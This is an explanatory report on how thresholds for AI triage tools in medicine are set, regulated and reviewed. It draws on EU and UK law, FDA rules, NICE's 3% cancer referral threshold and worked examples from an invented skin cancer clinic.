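The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify because it is a regulated product that an outside body must assess before sale, or a safety component of such a product. Many diagnostic tools qualify this way, because EU law treats them as medical devices. A system can also qualify because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes emergency patient triage.

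The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classifies software that ranks patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it performs no clinical assessment, along with chatbots that sort people in a mental health crisis by urgency. It leaves out software for scheduling medical appointments because scheduling doesn't relate to life-threatening emergencies. That distinction could be hard to apply in a GP practice. Software that only fills free slots has no referral threshold, but software that uses a woman's description of her mole to offer her an appointment in six weeks has classified her case as non-urgent, even if its maker calls it a scheduling tool.

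None of the duties for high-risk systems applied yet in December 2026. Amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July had postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An emergency department's ranking software could therefore come under the duties eight months before a skin cancer tool.

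Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 9 will require the provider, usually the manufacturer, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance. These thresholds are pass marks for the test, such as 95% sensitivity, not the score at which the tool refers a patient. Defining them in advance should stop a provider from picking a flattering target after seeing its results, but the provider still picks the target and doesn't have to state a cost ratio.

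Article 14 requires human oversight. The people who supervise a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override its results. The Act doesn't generally require a person to check each result, so it wouldn't necessarily prevent a clinic from letting software discharge patients. A supervising dermatologist who saw the decision to send Joan home could reverse it, but Article 14 wouldn't give the dermatologist a say in the threshold behind it.

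The EU's Medical Devices Regulation already applies, and it comes closer to specifying whose costs count. Manufacturers must show that a device's risks are acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient. Saving a hospital money is not by itself a benefit to the patient, so a manufacturer that raised its threshold only to save appointments would struggle to justify the extra missed cancers, unless it could show that shorter queues led to earlier treatment. However, the manufacturer weighs the risks and benefits itself, and the regulation doesn't require it to ask patients how they would weigh missed cancers against unnecessary referrals.

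### The UK's national commission

The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older EU rules and use a similar test of risks against benefits. They also leave the threshold to the manufacturer, and NICE's conditional approval of DERM didn't change this.

These rules may change. An independent commission published its advice in September 2026 (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). It wants a staged rollout of new tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The recommendations are not law, and the government is due to respond separately.

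Monitoring would at least show a threshold's effects in practice. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the commission as saying that AI products may "perform differently in different settings". For example, a regulator that checked only a tool's sensitivity and specificity before sale wouldn't see how many more false alarms it raises per cancer found in a clinic where cancer is rare.

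There is little evidence of this kind for general practice. Alamoudi and colleagues describe a review of 22 studies of AI triage, 19 of which used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The other three, in primary care, relied on invented cases or interviews. Studies also rarely report missed cases and false alarms separately for different groups of patients. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest reviewing a tool whenever the gap in sensitivity between groups exceeds a set limit, such as five percentage points. For example, if a tool found 95% of urgent cases among fluent English speakers and 88% among other patients, the provider would have to act. Lowering the threshold for the second group might close the gap, but it would also cause more false alarms in that group.

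The commission also found that the public supports AI in health care only with strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about when it is in use, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026). A patient who is told that software read her photograph would also need to know how suspicious her mole had to look before the software referred her.

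### Can a hospital change the threshold?

A hospital can normally change the threshold if the manufacturer built in that option and the regulator's clearance or certificate covers it. Some tuberculosis tools allow this, and WHO advises programmes to choose their own threshold. A hospital can also apply its own threshold if the tool displays a score and the instructions allow it. American image triage tools rarely offer this choice, because the FDA limits their output to triage and notification.

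If the threshold is fixed, the hospital usually has to ask the manufacturer to change it. In the United States, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and a new threshold could easily do so. To avoid needing a new clearance for each change, the manufacturer can ask FDA to authorise a plan for future changes in advance, including adjustments for each hospital. For example, the plan could allow the manufacturer to set the threshold anywhere between two tested limits, using a method FDA had already reviewed.

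A hospital that altered the software would take a legal risk. The FDA could treat the hospital as a "remanufacturer" if the change significantly affected the device's performance. In the EU, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, and the AI Act will add a similar rule for substantial modifications to high-risk systems. These duties could include running new trials and preparing a safety file, which few hospitals would want to do for a small change to the threshold.

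These rules protect patients from a manager who raises the threshold to clear a waiting list. They also stop a hospital from correcting a threshold that doesn't suit its patients, and give the manufacturer most of the control over a value judgement that has little to do with engineering.

The hospital still controls what happens after the tool gives its result. It can have a dermatologist check every patient the tool clears, or see some groups of patients regardless of the result. Both have much the same effect as lowering the threshold, without changing the software. Making a fixed tool less cautious is harder, because someone has to review its referrals before cancelling any, which uses up the staff time the hospital wanted to save.

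### The American Medical Association leaves it to physicians

Professional bodies could advise their members on what balance to look for. The American Medical Association (AMA) and a group of specialty societies produced the *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) for physicians who are considering an AI tool, and updated it in February 2026. The guide "does not define what constitutes appropriate risk-taking" in any clinical setting. It gives physicians questions to help them decide what makes sense for their own practice.

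The guide usefully warns against vendors who advertise a single figure, such as accuracy, without explaining the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. It suggests asking how far clinicians can adjust the tool's logic to fit local standards. It also advises that emergency triage tools should emphasise sensitivity, even if this may produce more false alarms, because missing a critical case is so dangerous. But this advice is too vague to set a threshold, since it would fit a cost ratio of missed cases to false alarms of either 5 or 500.

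The AMA can reasonably decline to give a number, because a rural clinic and a city emergency department have different patients and resources, and one ratio might suit neither. But a physician who follows the guide may find that the vendor has already fixed the threshold and won't change it. The guide is also meant to help clinicians, IT staff, operations staff and purchasing teams agree about a tool, but it doesn't include patients in that group.

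### How England arrived at 3%

NICE's 2015 guideline on suspected cancer recommends urgent referral for adults whose symptoms carry a cancer risk of about 3% or more. The previous guideline, from 2005, had no single threshold, and few of its recommendations covered symptoms with a risk below 5%. The 2015 committee wanted a lower figure so that doctors would find more cancers early. It agreed on 3% after also considering the cost of extra referrals and the harm that tests do to people without cancer.

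By the usual formula, lowering the threshold from 5% to 3% raises the cost ratio from 19 to about 32. Suppose 1,000 people have symptoms that carry a 4% risk of cancer. The 5% threshold would give none of them an urgent referral, while the 3% threshold would refer them all, finding 40 cancers and causing 960 false alarms. That is 24 false alarms per cancer found, so the change is worthwhile for someone whose cost ratio is 32 but not for someone whose ratio is 19.

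The committee chose 3% by judgement, not by calculating a cost ratio, but its exceptions fit the formula. It accepted a lower threshold for some tests that GPs can order themselves, such as blood tests and chest X-rays, which do less harm and cost less than a specialist referral. It also accepted a lower threshold for children and young people, who have more years of life to lose, but gave no figure.

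Patients' preferences played only a limited part in setting the threshold. NICE's guideline committees include patient or carer members, but this one didn't derive the threshold from a survey of how many false alarms patients would accept. If it had used answers like those Hollinghurst and colleagues collected in GP waiting rooms, the figure would probably have been lower. The guideline asks GPs to discuss with patients how involved they want to be in referral decisions. The guideline isn't binding, so a GP with good reason can refer Joan at 2%.

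Because the figure is public, anyone can work out the ratio it implies and argue for a different one, which patients at a skin clinic can't do with DERM's thresholds.

The guideline applies its 3% threshold to groups of people with the same symptoms, not to individuals, so it would be a mistake to copy it into an AI tool without further thought. Suppose 1,000 people share a symptom with an average risk of 3%, but half of them have a 5% risk and the other half a 1% risk. A GP following the guideline would refer all 1,000. Software that used the same 3% threshold but could tell the two halves apart would refer only the 500 at higher risk. It would avoid 495 false alarms but miss five people with cancer whom the GP would have referred.

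The harm of a false alarm also depends on where in the pathway it happens. The 3% threshold is for a GP deciding whether to send someone to a specialist service. In the Bradford clinic, DERM is used when the patient is already in the building, and a dermatologist can normally see her that day. She has already taken the afternoon off and been through much of the worry, so one more examination is less of a burden than the original referral was. If the dermatologist has time, the threshold there should be below 3%.

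## How can the parties settle on one threshold and keep it under review?

Regulators mostly don't set the threshold, so the people who run, use and pay for a triage tool have to agree on one. In the invented skin clinic, suppose the patients think a missed cancer is as bad as 199 false alarms, the dermatologists say 32 and the managers say nine. The clinic can run its tool at setting A, which misses fewer cancers, or setting B, which raises fewer false alarms. A is better if a missed cancer is worse than about 98 false alarms, so the patients want A and the dermatologists and managers want B.

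### Four ways to combine the weights

| Rule | What it assumes | Whom it can override |
|---|---|---|
| Average the cost ratios | Everyone's ratio is on the same scale | Anyone whose ratio is far from the average |
| Let one party decide | That party takes the others' harms into account | Everyone else |
| Add up all health effects and costs | Health, time and money can be converted into one unit | People whose losses are hard to price |
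| Set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum number of referrals | Some setting meets both limits | Whoever has to give way if none does |

Averaging seems fair, but the result depends on the method. The plain average of the three ratios is 80. Averaging the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the harm of a missed cancer (1/199, 1/32 and 1/9) gives a ratio of about 20. The first method is right if everybody minds a false alarm equally and they disagree only about missed cancers, and the second is right if everybody minds a missed cancer equally. The parties can't tell from the ratios alone which is true.

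Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem in *The continuous net benefit*, which arises when a tool's net benefit is averaged over people who have different thresholds. In their example, half of a population has a threshold of 10% but hardly anything to gain or lose, while the other half has a threshold of 11% and faces a life-or-death decision. Giving both halves equal weight would count the trivial decisions as much as the vital ones.

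Averaging also lets a party gain influence by exaggerating. If the patients gave a ratio of 4,250, like the median patient in Boone's bowel screening study, the plain average would rise to about 1,430 and the clinic would do better to refer everyone. The median would stay at 32, but the patients' answer would make no difference, however strongly they felt. Either way, the clinic may count the same harm twice, because a dermatologist who says 32 has probably already considered the harm a missed cancer does to a patient.

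Letting one party set the threshold is quick and makes it clear who is responsible. This also happens when a clinic buys a tool with a fixed threshold. Wynants and colleagues say that patients and physicians often value outcomes differently, and that patients' views "ultimately matter more". That is a good reason to let patients say how bad a late diagnosis or a biopsy would be for them, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much of a dermatologist's time to use.

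The Ghana tuberculosis model followed the third rule, though it left out some harms. *Integrating economic considerations into cutpoint selection may help align clinical decision support* proposes a general version, which is to choose the threshold with the highest net monetary benefit (the monetary value of the health gained minus the costs). Wynants and colleagues add that a calculation for society as a whole should include losses such as time off work, and needs a figure for how much society will pay for better health.

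Suppose finding a cancer sooner gives a patient another six months of full health, which the health service values at £10,000, and saves £2,000 in later treatment. A false alarm costs £100 in staff time, £60 in lost work and £40 in worry. The ratio of benefit to cost is 12,000 / 200, or 60, so the clinic should choose B. If the analyst leaves out the lost work and the worry, the ratio is 120 and the clinic should choose A. Mandell (2026), in *Economic Analyses in Clinical Decision Making*, notes that the perspective of an analysis determines which costs go into it. Even a full calculation can be unfair to some people. For example, one that values time by lost wages assigns no cost to a retired woman's afternoon.

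Limits are easier to negotiate because each party only has to name the worst result it would accept. A cap on referrals may do little harm if it is close to the number the tool would refer anyway. In an example from *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, a model with a 20% threshold selects 58 of every 1,000 people for treatment. Capping the number at 52 raises the threshold to about 21%. The net benefit hardly changes, because the benefits and the costs of treatment fall by almost the same amount. The people who lose treatment were just above the threshold and had little to gain from being treated.

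### When no setting meets both limits

The skin clinic's limits are much further apart. Suppose the patients insist on 97% sensitivity and the hospital can see 3,000 of every 10,000 people. Setting A finds 98% of cancers but needs 5,288 appointments, while setting B needs 2,914 but finds only 94%. More discussion about cost ratios won't produce a setting that satisfies both sides, so they have four options left.

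**Add capacity.** Setting A needs 2,288 more appointments than the hospital has. At £100 each, they would cost about £229,000.

**The parties could find a better tool.** A tool that found 97% of the 600 cancers with 3,000 referrals could raise at most 2,418 false alarms, so it would need a specificity of at least 74%. Setting B already has a specificity of 75%, so the new tool would have to find 18 more cancers with almost no extra false alarms.

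**A dermatologist could check the middle group's photographs remotely.** This group is the 2,374 people whom setting A refers and setting B sends home, and 24 of them have cancer. If she did as well as the dermatologists in the DERM-005 trial, who found 97% of cancers and cleared 72% of other lesions, she would find 23 of the 24 and refer about 660 people without cancer. The clinic would then find almost 98% of all cancers with about 3,600 appointments, which is still 600 too many but far fewer than setting A needs. She might do worse in practice, because these moles are probably harder to judge than average.

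A 97% minimum sensitivity allows 18 missed cancers per 10,000 patients, and setting B misses 36. Patients might accept the extra misses for a year while the hospital hires staff, or the hospital might instead let people wait longer. It should say openly which limit it has relaxed and by how much. A clinic could also relax the sensitivity limit without telling anyone, for example by no longer counting basal cell carcinomas as missed cases. The reported sensitivity might then reach 97% even though the clinic sent the same people home.

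### How to ask people for their weights

To choose between settings A and B, the clinic only has to know whether a party's cost ratio is above or below 98, not its exact value. It could therefore ask whether 12 missed cancers and 4,700 false alarms would be better or worse than 36 missed cancers and 2,350 false alarms.

A patient panel is a good way to ask this. Perhaps 15 patients would spend a day with the figures, question a dermatologist, and hear from someone who had a false alarm and someone whose cancer was missed. They would have time to change their minds, as some of Boone's participants did after learning more about the harms. But 15 people may not resemble the clinic's other patients, and whoever chooses the speakers can influence the result.

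A discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options with different numbers of benefits and harms, can reach many more people, but it is harder to be sure they understand the questions. Dennison and colleagues removed three true-or-false questions that checked understanding, because people found them intimidating and dropped out. The patient representatives who helped design the survey also recommended leaving out the harms of screening. The researchers kept the harms in, since a survey without them can't show how many harms people would accept.

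A clinic can use the standard gamble to value each outcome separately. Quinlan, O'Brien and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral*, described 11 possible consequences of breast symptoms to women aged 30 to 60 who had no symptoms, and asked what risk of death each woman would take to avoid each one. Unlike a single ratio, these separate values let a clinic see whether a woman has a low threshold because she fears a late diagnosis or because she doesn't mind tests.

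The simplest method is to ask people at what risk they would want a referral, as Hollinghurst and colleagues did in GP waiting rooms. *Patient preferences for investigating cancer related symptoms in Australian general practice* (2024) criticises earlier surveys of this kind for telling people that their symptoms might mean cancer and then offering them one test or nothing. Most people would probably choose the test. A better question would include risks below 1%, state the waiting time, and offer an alternative such as seeing the GP again in a month.

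The clinic should ask clinicians and patients what threshold they would accept before it sees how well a tool performs. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers to choose a threshold, or a range of them, with clinicians and patient focus groups before calculating net benefit. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return is no better than treating everyone when the threshold is below 38%, but it is useful at higher thresholds. A seller who had already seen that result could make the model look good by declaring 40% to 70% the reasonable range.

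Wynants and colleagues warn against fixing the final threshold before anyone has tested the tool thoroughly, because its errors also affect which threshold is best. The parties can follow both pieces of advice by agreeing on a range first and choosing a point within it once they know how the tool performs on local patients.

### Labels for the values in a model

A clinic that buys a tool may not know what weights its maker chose. In 2026, a group led by Isaac Kohane proposed a label that would disclose them. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* explains that some tools may prioritise saving money, while others favour patients' autonomy or aggressive treatment.

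The "Values In the Model" label would work like a food nutrition label. Testers would give the tool difficult cases in which values conflict and compare its answers with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others. For a triage tool, the most useful entry would be the cost ratio implied by its threshold, along with the missed cases and false alarms to expect.

So far there is little data to put on such labels. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* reports a pilot with one cancer case and one heart case. With no patient preference stated, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its own advice 4 out of 5 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its own 2 in both. The paper concludes that each model would need a separate label for each area of medicine. But with one case per area, the difference between areas could be due to the particular patients, and a model's rating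 of its own advice may not match a doctor's.

A larger study shows how much the results depend on who designs the test. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 American physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. Each option carried tags for whether it promoted or violated four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. The researchers attached the tags while preparing the cases, and physicians who reviewed them changed the tags in 36% of the cases. The researchers then used each model's choices to work out how much weight it gave each value. When they repeated the analysis with new tags from eight physicians, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking for only two.

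The comparison with physicians was more stable, with mostly the same models remaining closest to the physicians' choices or furthest from them. A label might therefore reliably show that a model is unusual even if it can't rank the model's values. Chandak and colleagues also say their results apply only to the versions they tested, so a label could be out of date after an update.

Even an accurate label wouldn't settle a disagreement. It could help a hospital choose between tools, but a patient at the clinic gets whichever tool the hospital bought. If the label showed a ratio of 36, the patients who wanted 199 and the managers who wanted 9 would both still object.

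### What to write down

Once the parties have agreed, they should record the decision in a form a patient could read. If the skin clinic adopts the ratio of 60 from the cost calculation and therefore uses setting B, its record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cost ratio | One missed cancer is as bad as 60 false alarms. |
| Who chose it | The hospital board, after hearing from a patient panel and the dermatologists. The panel wanted 97% sensitivity, and the board accepted 94% for one year because the clinic has only 3,000 appointments. |
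| Expected results per 10,000 patients | 36 missed cancers and 2,350 false alarms. |
| Default for patients who state no preference | Setting B. Any patient the tool clears can ask a dermatologist to check her photographs. |
| Triggers for review | A software update, more than 3,000 referrals, more missed cancers than expected, or the end of the year. |

The expected results matter as much as the ratio because the clinic can check actual results against them. If the tool raises 3,500 false alarms instead of the expected number, either the tool or the patients have changed. The name of the decision-maker matters too, because somebody has to answer when a patient asks why her mole wasn't referred.

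The AMA's guide suggests asking whether the seller or the buyer is responsible for monitoring a tool, and how the buyer will review and approve updates. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* argues that organisations should decide, before they start using a system, what would make them stop. The parties can agree on these conditions more easily before anyone has an interest in ignoring them.

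A fixed review date is useful because a threshold can otherwise stay in place for years without anyone defending it. England's 3% threshold for cancer referrals dates from 2015, and Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, asked whether to reconsider it. A review can also estimate the effect of a new threshold before anyone adopts it. Moore, Price and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people*, used the records of 150,921 adults in England to see how many would qualify for urgent investigation at thresholds of 1%, 2% and 3%.

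### Following up the patients who went home

The clinic will quickly learn about its false alarms, because a dermatologist sees those patients, but it won't automatically learn about its missed cases. Suppose the tool gets worse and misses 72 cancers instead of 36. The clinic would find 528 cancers instead of 564, a fall of 6%, and might conclude that fewer of its patients had cancer that year.

Riley and colleagues say that a proper test of a model needs the outcome for every participant, and their checklist includes whether researchers determined it in a similar way for everyone. A clinic that takes biopsies from the people it refers and never contacts the rest does not meet that criterion. It could cheaply search cancer records a year later for everyone it did not refer, but it would find only the cancers diagnosed by then.

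The clinic therefore also needs to examine a random sample of the people it didn't refer. The sample has to be quite large. At setting B, the clinic sends home 7,086 people, and about one in 200 of them has cancer. A sample of 500 would contain two or three cancers if the tool worked as expected and about five if it missed twice as many. Chance could easily produce that difference.

Sampling mainly from people just below the threshold is more efficient. The middle group of 2,374 contains 24 of the 36 missed cancers, so a random 1,000 of them should include about ten. The clinic could set its trigger at 16 missed cancers. Chance alone would set it off about one year in 20, but if the number of missed cancers in this group doubled, the clinic would notice about 85% of the time. It should also examine some people with very low scores, in case the tool has started to give such scores to people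 with a particular kind of cancer.
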